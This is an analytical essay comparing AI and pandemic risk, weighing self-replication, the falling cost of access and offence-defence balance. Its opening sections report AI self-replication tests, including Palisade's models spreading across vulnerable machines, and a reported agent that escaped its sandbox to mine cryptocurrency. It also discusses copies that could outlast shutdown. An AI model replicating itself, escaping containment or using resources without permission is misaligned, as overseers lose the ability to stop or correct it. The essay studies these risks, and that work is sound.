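The core of an AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The file is easy to copy, but a copy does nothing until it runs on a machine with enough memory and processing power. The equivalent of a susceptible person is therefore a machine that can run the model and that a copy can rent or break into. R would be the average number of other machines on which one running copy starts a new copy before someone removes the first.

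The definition of a copy is less clear for an AI than for a virus. *personality self replicators* points out that a model's weights are hard to move because the files are large, but some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. In one 2026 experiment, the weights took up 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. An agent that copied only its text files could spread much more easily, but each copy would still need access to a model. If the model ran on a company's servers, the company could cut off that copy's access.

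### Tests of self-copying

In an early study, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two fairly weak models had made running copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. A review of that work, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, found statistical gaps. The models had also only copied themselves to a separate file system, which is easier than obtaining another machine and staying on it.

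The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests were simplified, and the institute found no evidence that models tried to replicate spontaneously. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute also thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world at that time, partly because they struggled to obtain computing power and keep access to it.

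The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, tests the separate skills that replication would require. A model that lacks some of these skills probably cannot replicate on its own, but the institute does not claim that a model with all of them could combine them successfully. Raizada and Chavarria (2025) used a stricter definition in *SOCK*, under which a copy must run, persist and be able to replicate again in different computing environments. The models they tested struggled significantly to meet it, partly because they lost track of earlier information and made poor decisions when several of them had to work together.

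By May 2026, models could complete the whole sequence under favourable conditions. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told models to spread through a chain of computers it had deliberately made easy to break into. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year, and that of OpenAI's from 0 to 33 per cent. In some trials the new copy carried out the next attack. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that people might soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly replied that the test systems were "like soft jelly" and that the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

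O'Reilly's objection matters for predicting what would happen on a real network, but it does not explain the rise in success on the same kind of test. The models' size may be a more lasting obstacle. Other specialists told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention, and that the most powerful models need too much hardware to spread like an ordinary worm. They were more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

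Smaller models would avoid some of these difficulties. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study published by Anthropic in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggested that small models might be only months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices. One small model set itself up on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They also ran a larger model across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or a 400-token page in about 17 minutes. In a separate test on a closed network of eight simulated devices, the model GLM-5.2 completed the full copying cycle and reached all eight in four of five trials.

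The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the limits of this last test. The simulated devices were unprotected, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying also ran on a separate server, because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right that no model in this test ran on the devices it was spreading to. The forecast assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate. If they do, one should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

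Kurtzer's objection does not apply to every experiment. In Palisade's tests, the new copies ran on the machines the models had broken into. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes an academic prototype of a computer virus that also runs AI models on the graphics processors of the computers it infects.

These results suggest a trade-off between how capable a copy is and how many machines can run it. The strongest models need expensive hardware, much of it in data centres whose owners would probably notice an intruder. Small models could run on far more machines, but more slowly and with less skill. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of such a replicator to double over days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would become 1,024 in a month. The trade-off will weaken if small models keep improving. The replicator would also have no central point that anyone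 could switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting people to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay".

### Harm from AI without self-copying

An AI system might not need to replicate to do lasting harm. A single system with control over weapons or an electricity grid could cause a disaster without leaving its owners' data centre. Companies also run copies of popular models on many thousands of chips to serve paying customers, so a dangerous fault in such a model would spread even if the model never copied itself. Self-replication would matter more when a company tried to shut the model down, because copies outside the company's control could keep running.

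An AI system can also misuse resources without copying itself. Live Science mentions a December 2025 report by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who said that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This is closer to what people fear from misaligned AI than a test in which researchers tell a model to copy itself, though the agent is not said to have made any copies.

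### How AI copies differ from pathogens

A pathogen has no aims. Its mutations are random, and the variants that spread best become more common, whether or not they make people more ill. AI copies might pursue a goal, share what they learned, divide work among themselves, and hide or change their methods when people began to remove them. Even the small model in Zhou and Freeman's hardware test could work out how to run on unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware cannot do. An R estimated from the first week of an AI outbreak might therefore be a poor guide to its spread in the second.

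The difficulties that Raizada and Chavarria found with groups of models suggest that coordination is not guaranteed. Copies with the same weights might still work against each other if they had different instructions or information. Their similarity could also make them easier to stop, because a method that detected or disabled one might work on all the others. Pathogens, by contrast, become more varied as they mutate, so immunity to one strain may not protect against the next.

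The number of copies is also a reasonable guide to harm for a deadly pathogen, but less so for AI. Every infection puts a person at risk, whereas an AI copy might do nothing except keep itself running. Ten thousand such copies on household devices could be less dangerous than one capable system in charge of a power grid.

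## The falling cost of access

Even a virus that spreads by itself needs somebody to release it. The second criterion concerns how many people are able to start a catastrophe, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. The money, equipment and skill needed to cause mass harm fall over time.
2. As they fall, more people become able to cause it.
3. A few people want to.
4. Sooner or later, somebody who wants to will also be able to, and will try.

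Scharfman and Strahle (2026) wrote *Biosecurity Strategy* for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and funds projects in biosecurity. They expect small teams and individuals to gain abilities that only state programmes once had, because bioengineering is getting cheaper and AI models are getting better at biology. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk that updates his 2020 book on existential risk, adds that very few people want to use a catastrophic biological weapon, but that a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include one of them. That last step follows from the arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual if willingness does not depend on ability, but the earlier steps need evidence.

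### What has become cheaper

DNA sequencing, which means reading the genetic code, has become far cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost since 2001 at the centres it funds. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and around $500 by 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's figures. That is a fall of about 190,000-fold. If the cost had only halved every two years, in line with Moore's Law for computer hardware, it would have fallen about 1,400-fold. The actual cost began to drop much faster than Moore's Law in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines. The figures exclude most of the cost of analysing the data afterwards.

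DNA synthesis matters more to the argument than sequencing, and its price has fallen much less smoothly. Rob Carlson, who has published price curves for sequencing and synthesis since 2003, wrote on his site synthesis.cc (2014) that prices "have stopped falling precipitously", and invited readers to show the data to anyone who claimed an exponential decline. He later noted that companies had often sold DNA below cost, so investors may have partly subsidized the low prices (synthesis.cc, 2022). His most recent update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), adds that no manufacturer has released a new synthesis instrument since 2008. Productivity has probably risen inside companies that build their own machines, but outsiders cannot measure it.

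Synthetic DNA is cheap. In August 2026, four suppliers advertised genes at 7 to 15 cents per base pair (one letter of the genetic code), with a median of 11 cents, according to BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index*. At the median price, a gene of 1,000 letters costs $110.

Advocates of the argument often mention a Canadian team that reconstructed the extinct horsepox virus, which is harmless to people. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* puts the cost at about $100,000 plus labour. Some scientists were shocked, but Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said in CIDRAP's *Canadian group creates poxvirus, prompting dual-use discussion* that it "shouldn't surprise anyone". Scharfman and Strahle cite the price as evidence that the barrier to engineering weapons is falling. But that price excludes the labour of a team led by a professor of medical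 microbiology, which an untrained person could not supply. The figure is good evidence that the materials are affordable, but it doesn't show how many people could use them.

Ord's claim is about skill as well as price. He says that people with less skill and simpler laboratories can quickly repeat the latest breakthroughs. Techniques often spread this way, but not always. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews with a group that had synthesised a virus. The interviews suggested that repeating the work was difficult and slow, even for virologists who knew the experimental system.

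### The case that skill is the real barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes the fullest objection. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that the greatest obstacle was a lack of specialised knowledge. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) lists the programmes she draws on as those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the cult Aum Shinrikyo.

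In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that analysts wrongly concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make because they borrowed their framework from nuclear weapons. Controlling the scarce materials for a nuclear bomb goes a long way towards controlling the weapon. Most biological equipment has ordinary uses and is on general sale, but getting equipment is not what makes biological weapons difficult to produce.

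Much of the difficulty lay in tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Biologists sometimes remark that their cells look happy, for example, but cannot tell a beginner what a happy cell looks like. They may not even know which of their own habits make an experiment work. Living organisms are also sensitive to small differences in water, air and handling, so a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another. Experience with one organism is little help with the next, so a group that switches organisms after a failure has to start again.

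Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but it took five years to get production working. The staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions until a team of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took a further three years of experiments. The finished weapon still differed from the original. At another Soviet institute, leading virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists were teaching them. Veterans of the American programme, who had nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades.

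No single person can hold all the necessary knowledge, because some of it belongs to a team and is largely lost when the team breaks up. After the organism is designed, a weapon must still pass through several stages. Each stage needs different specialists, and a mistake in one can ruin the work of the others. A programme therefore depends on managers who can get these specialists to learn from each other. Secrecy makes this harder because covert groups organise themselves to avoid detection. Even the threat of an inspection or a police visit has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy some of their stocks.

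Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive outside any state. Seiichi Endo, a senior member, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but the cult's attempts at biological weapons failed. It killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve gas. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only two successful state biological weapons programmes, the American and the Soviet, and considers even their success limited.

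Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University also stresses the role of tacit knowledge in both state and non-state weapons programmes. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but thinks the possibility "remains distant".

Experts can overlook the problem as well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he answered that of course they could. She asked him to talk through the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know or another specialist they would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same.

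All this is strong evidence against the idea that cheap DNA has made mass killing possible for anyone. It is less reliable as a forecast, partly because the programmes are old. The American one ended in 1969, the Soviet one in the early 1990s, and Aum's in 1995. Several of the best-documented difficulties concern anthrax, which armies wanted in bulk. It is unclear how far they apply to a contagious agent, though the Soviet smallpox factory also needed the designers' help on site. Terrorists have also made few serious attempts. Even if one attempt in five succeeded, five in a row would fail about a third of the time.

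### Whether an attacker could buy the skill

The usual reply is that technology replaces skill. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* predicted that automation would make the remaining technical hurdles easier for terrorists to overcome. An article quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* called synthetic biology a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". It argued that the field exists to make biology easier to engineer, so success would remove the barrier for everybody. But having that aim doesn't show that the field has achieved it, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the idea that biology is rapidly losing its need for skill as one of several myths about the field.

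The reply is more convincing for services that people can already buy. A researcher who orders a gene can use it without the tacit knowledge needed to make DNA, because the supplier's staff and machines do that work. Vogel mentions that others worry about automated "cloud laboratories", which would carry out experiments for remote customers. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* also suggests that robotics could reduce the competence an attacker needs.

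An attacker who buys services still has to choose what to order, put the pieces together and recognise when something has gone wrong. Suppliers can also refuse suspicious customers. This makes purchased skill easier to police than an attacker's own skill, but only if suppliers check their orders, which US federal law does not require.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the objection more directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that people overrate tacit knowledge, because words can convey much of what makes a technical project succeed, and AI models are good at words. Among other cases, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make explosives. His case shows that determination can make up for a lack of professional training in some technical work, but it is less persuasive about biology, because living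 organisms vary more from batch to batch than chemicals do.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a beginner cannot tell when an AI model's instructions contain a serious error, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone practical skill. She accepts that AI may help experts to diagnose problems. Researchers have begun to test these claims directly by giving novices AI help with laboratory work, which should be more informative than arguing from programmes that closed decades ago.

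The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Cheap DNA, services and AI help trained biologists more than complete beginners, so the next people to become capable will probably be those who are already close, which makes it important to know who they are.

### Whether capable people want to cause mass death

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei suggests that someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers in huge numbers. The people who do want to are more often disturbed and lack the patience or skill. Ability and motive may be negatively correlated, and this may have protected the world so far.

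Amodei acknowledges exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician, and Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, worked in biodefence. There is also evidence that terrorists tend to be fairly well educated, which seems to conflict with his view. He explains this as a selection effect. If an attack is difficult, only capable people will manage it, even if most people with the motive are not capable. Crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person.

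He worries that AI will break the correlation by giving the disturbed loner the abilities of the virologist. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in a country of ten million have the skill to carry out an attack, and that one in ten million of them would use it. The expected number of attackers is 0.001. If everyone else acquired the skill, and one in a million of them would use it, the expected number would rise to about ten. The number of capable people would have grown a thousandfold, but the expected number of attackers would have grown ten-thousandfold. If motive and ability were independent, both would have grown by the same factor.

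So a negative correlation is reassuring for now, but alarming if the barrier disappears. It also implies that the danger would rise slowly at first, because the first people to gain the ability would be students, technicians and scientists in neighbouring fields, who presumably resemble today's experts in temperament. The danger would rise steeply only if the ability reached people with no such training, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the least likely step.

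Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people who could carry out a biological attack with AI help might not choose to, though he has rarely seen anyone raise it. An attack might infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people, does not fit the military fantasies of many violent men, and would require months of patience. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because some terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and the motive has to occur only once. But he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

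His essay also gives evidence that motives shift for reasons unrelated to technology. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. Amodei attributes the change to imitation, since no new technology explains it. If he is right, nobody can assume that the share of people willing to attack will stay at the level past crimes suggest. It could remain near zero for decades and then jump after one notorious attack. Second Thoughts suggests that a large economic upheaval could also raise it by leaving many more people angry and adrift.

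The evidence about motive is thin, and many of the people who write about it have something at stake. Amodei's company sells the technology he warns about. Second Thoughts observes that the people who understand the risk best work in laboratories and government and rarely publish on it, so advocacy groups write about it instead, and those groups have an incentive to focus on the worst cases.

### The two prices of AI

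The cost of access to AI depends on whether a person wants to build the world's most capable system or use one that is nearly as good.

Training the most advanced AI models gets more expensive every year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year. Costs are rising even though a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. Developers use five times as much computation each year, so their costs grow about 3.4 times (5 ÷ 1.49).

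Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's own database and finds that the record cost has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, roughly doubling each year. All these estimates are uncertain, but they all show the cost rising. Ord concludes that a laboratory aiming at artificial general intelligence can no longer be a non-profit or a rich company's side project, and that it needs a very large corporate partner, which will want products quickly.

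Matching an existing AI model gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an analysis of how the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Another analysis there found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best systems within a year. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

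Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure. In October, Epoch put the gap at six to seven months for finding and exploiting software flaws. *How far behind are open models* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public tests. Even ten months is a short time to prepare a defence.

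Cheaper access makes misuse more affordable. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A company that rents out a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and improve its safeguards. Nobody can do this reliably once the weights are public, because users can remove the guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Keeping a dangerous ability behind a company's safeguards therefore delays its spread only by months, unless developers of open models also withhold it.

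Loss of control over a frontier AI system is closer to Bostrom's Type 2a, since a handful of companies with ordinary commercial motives could cause it. The four-step argument therefore does not apply, and rising training costs might even reduce the number of companies that could cause such a loss.

How long the danger would stay with those few companies depends on what makes a system uncontrollable. If a fixed level of ability is enough, many other developers, including less careful ones, will reach it within a year or so. If a system has to be stronger than everything that might be used to contain it, the risk stays at the frontier, because defenders will have better models than one that is months behind. Amodei draws a similar distinction between human threats. He worries most about the strongest actors when the threat is seizing power, which requires overcoming everyone else, and about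 the most numerous actors when the threat is destruction, which can be much easier than defence.

Biology has a similar split between deliberate attacks and accidents. Ord is particularly concerned about gain-of-function research, and says laboratories' record of escapes is much worse than people realise. Such an escape would come from skilled professionals with no wish to harm anyone. Cheaper DNA would add to this risk mainly by allowing more laboratories to do the research.

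## Whether attack is easier than defence

An attacker who has the skill and the motive will still fail if other people can stop the attack or limit its effects. The third criterion, offence dominance, is the claim that defenders usually can't do this, because causing the harm takes far fewer resources than preventing or containing it.

### Measuring the balance

The idea of comparing attack with defence comes from military theory. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage.

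*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) extends this definition to cyberattacks and other conflicts in which success is a matter of degree. Its measure is D/A, where D is what the defender spends and A is the least an attacker must spend to expect a given amount of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack, and a technology is offence-dominant when the ratio is far above 1. The ratio depends on the attacker's goal. Making a few hundred people ill might be cheap even if killing 15 per cent of humanity would be extremely expensive, so the same technology could favour the attacker for the first goal and the defender for the second.

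Even a very high ratio of defence cost to attack cost (D/A) does not guarantee that the attacker wins, because the two sides seldom have equal budgets. If an attack costs $100,000 and stopping it costs $1 billion, D/A is 10,000. But rich governments can easily find $1 billion, while a would-be mass murderer may have neither $100,000 nor the skill to use it.

People who call a technology offence-dominant sometimes mean that attacks happen faster than anyone can respond. A cheap vaccine is little use if it arrives after the disease has reached most people. They may also mean that the defender has to stop nearly every attack because the attacker needs only one success. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks will probably let through at least one in a series of 100. How much this matters depends on the damage one attack can do, since banks stay in business despite some card fraud but a city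 might not survive a single nuclear warhead.

In 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, compared attack and defence in biology on five factors. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarises their findings. Four factors favour the attacker: pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute vaccines, attacks cost less than defences, defenders must prepare for many threats while an attacker needs only one, and an attacker can keep trying after repeated failures. Only access to money, equipment and knowledge favours the defender, and this advantage may shrink. But the factors are not equally important, so counting them does not show whether attack is easier overall. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about how hard biological weapons are to make, the defenders' advantage in knowledge could outweigh the other four factors against most attackers.

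### How the balance changes with spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding is that the balance can shift when both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. In their model of software security, an attacker and a defender search separately for flaws in a program, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws.

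Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10 of them, the attacker can expect to find nine that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, that number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Extra spending by both sides on finding flaws therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Similarly, a half-built border wall is not much use if an army can go round it. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had twice the resources.

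This pattern requires the defender to be able to cover every weak point eventually. Missile defence probably doesn't meet this condition, because interceptors sometimes miss, and enough of them to form a wall would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its missile, about two out of ten missiles will get through against ten interceptors, and about 20 out of 100 against 100. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an expensive American plan to make nuclear missiles obsolete by shooting them down, which failed to remove the attacker's advantage.

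"Offence-dominant" therefore describes a technology at a certain level of spending, and that level may change. It will change in the defender's favour only if defenders spend the money, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out about companies and cyberattacks.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogen attacks to future work, but their conditions help explain why experts disagree about biology. If defenders need a separate vaccine or drug for each possible pathogen, they can never cover all their weak points, because there are more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants. If they can instead block the few routes by which any pathogen enters the body, they might be able to cover every weak point.

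### Why biology seems to favour the attacker

A single release of a contagious pathogen could be enough to start a pandemic. Few people would be immune to a new pathogen, and travellers could carry it to every continent before anyone recognised it, so defenders would have to protect the whole world.

Scientists can now design some vaccines very quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing them takes much longer. mRNA vaccines contain genetic instructions that cells use to make a protein, which alerts the immune system. Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can design the mRNA in hours, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Scientists published the sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine against it in December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that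 interval to 100 days. But if infections doubled unchecked every three days, starting from one case, they would exceed the world's population in 99 days. A real epidemic would slow down sooner, but a very fast one could still do most of its damage before a 100-day vaccine was ready.

An attacker might also design a pathogen to defeat the vaccine. Esvelt (2026) argues in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* that vaccines and drugs usually work because evolution cannot plan ahead, and that they will fail against a competent attacker who can plan around them. Defectors from the Soviet weapons programme said that it had tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Esvelt's argument is a good one about state programmes, but it is less convincing about small groups, which may struggle to produce any working weapon.

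Better AI may not solve the problem for defenders. The best closed models are months ahead of the open ones an attacker could download, but *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for an agent developed with a weaker one. Scharfman and Strahle add that AI models can improve much faster than anyone can build physical defences.

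*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, also calls the biological threat environment "offense‑dominant", because biological agents copy themselves while defence is "diffuse, resource‑intensive, and reactive". It recommends that the United States build enough monitoring, manufacturing capacity and medical research to make enemies lose confidence in biological weapons. It does not conclude that the country should hold biotechnology back. Deterrence would work best against governments that want a military advantage. It would do less to discourage the apocalyptic residual and nothing to prevent accidents, though the same preparations would still reduce the harm from both.

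### What a biological defence would have to achieve

Preventing every release is extremely difficult, but defenders can contain an outbreak without preventing every infection if they bring the reproduction number below 1. If this number is R without any defences, and defences block a share b of transmission, it falls to R(1 − b), which is below 1 when b is greater than 1 − 1/R. Defenders therefore have to block more than 67 per cent of transmission if R is 3, and more than 90 per cent if R is 10. Estimates of R for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18, which would require blocking 92 to 94 per cent.

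Several mediocre measures can together reach these thresholds. If masks, clean air and fewer meetings each independently blocked 60 per cent of transmission, only 6.4 per cent would remain (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and an R of 10 would fall to 0.64.

Snyder-Beattie, in *The Four Pillars*, proposes a defence of this kind. He leads the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder. He thinks it is hopeless to list the possible pathogens and develop a treatment for each, because a determined attacker could choose something that is not on the list. But every pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest route to protect. He therefore puts most emphasis on measures that should work against any pathogen:

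- **Protective equipment:** most of the world's critical workers would have access to a reusable rubber respirator within 24 hours.
- **"Biohardening":** people would make buildings safer with air filters, germicidal light, or vapours that kill microbes in the air.
- **Detection:** laboratories would routinely sequence all the genetic material in their samples, so they could notice a pathogen nobody had seen before.
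- **Medical countermeasures:** scientists would develop vaccines and drugs after identifying the threat, while the other measures bought them time.

A good respirator of this type filters out more than 99 per cent of particles, costs less than $50 and can last over ten years in storage. If both people in a meeting wear one that also filters the air they breathe out, the number of particles passing between them falls by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, so the estimate depends on prices falling well below $50. Even at $50 each, 40 million would cost less than one B-2 bomber.

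The number of people who wear respirators matters more than how well the respirators filter. Even if they worked perfectly, people who never wore one could still infect each other. If those people were a fifth of the population and everyone mixed at random, an R of 10 would fall to 2, and the epidemic would continue among them. An R of 3 would fall to 0.6, and the epidemic would die out. Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear respirators properly if infection means certain death. This seems reasonable for the worst pathogens, but people might be less careful about one that killed 5 per cent of those it infected, which could still cause a global catastrophe.

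People also have to take respirators off to eat and sleep, so they need clean places to live. Isolation could provide these if the disease spreads only between people, but keeping living spaces clean would be much harder if the pathogen survived in soil and dust. Far-UVC, a type of germicidal light, might be easy to install in existing buildings. Snyder-Beattie also wants research into whether people could clean the air in their homes with household materials, an idea he calls speculative.

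His target is to detect a new pathogen by the time it has infected about 0.1 per cent of people. If cases double every three days, half the population will have caught it 27 days later. That is far too short for a vaccine, but it may be long enough to hand out stockpiled respirators. He thinks detection will eventually favour defenders because it should be easier for an AI tool to recognise something dangerous than to design it. Detection would still depend on people collecting samples. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also sees promise in AI that could spot unusual patterns in human, animal and plant health data.

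*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) is more optimistic about medicine that targets particular viruses. Kaelber, a structural virologist at Rutgers University, says that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from nothing, so the most important defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. In a later interview, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), he discusses why he considers the danger real but does not expect it to end civilisation. He and Snyder-Beattie disagree largely about how different an attacker's virus could be from natural ones, and Kaelber may be right about the next few years even if Snyder-Beattie is right about the longer term. Respirators and clean air would help in both cases.

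In biology, attack therefore looks easier than defence at present levels of spending, but there is a plausible and fairly cheap way to change that. It is less clear whether anyone will pay for it. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* describes how the Trump administration proposed cutting $361 million, or about 36 per cent, from BARDA, the US agency that funds the development of medical countermeasures. The proposed cut is nearly three-quarters of the cost of Snyder-Beattie's American respirator stockpile.

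### The evidence from cybersecurity

For AI, the balance between attack and defence is easiest to measure in computer security, where AI models now find many software flaws for both attackers and defenders. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

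Attackers have continued to exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so if the total more than doubled, the number exploited did too, to around 1,400. But most of the recorded flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and defenders can fix the flaws they know about. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models.

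Other software is getting fixed much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent had a recorded fix, although some of the reports may have been recent.

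Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is hard to apply in practice because it assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but developers add new code all the time. Defenders might benefit from both sides increasingly using similar AI tools. If these tools tend to find the same flaws, attackers will find fewer that defenders have missed.

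The balance probably also differs between organisations. Microsoft can fix its products quickly, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many organisations struggle with even basic security and that AI can carry out some attacks in minutes. The same AI system could therefore make a large software company safer and a small hospital less safe. The figures for 2026 do not show that AI favours attackers in general, and they are little evidence about other kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats cybersecurity and biology separately. It cites a study that found biology already favours attackers, and says AI may increase their advantage.

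### Misaligned AI has no outside attacker

All these comparisons involve an attacker and a defender who each pay for their own side. With misaligned AI, the developer builds the system that poses the danger, so one company pays for both the threat and the protection. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends the theory from wars between states to AI's effects on society by comparing a system's capacity to cause harm with its capacity to reduce risks. It finds the overall balance unclear and contested, but it is still mostly about how people use AI.

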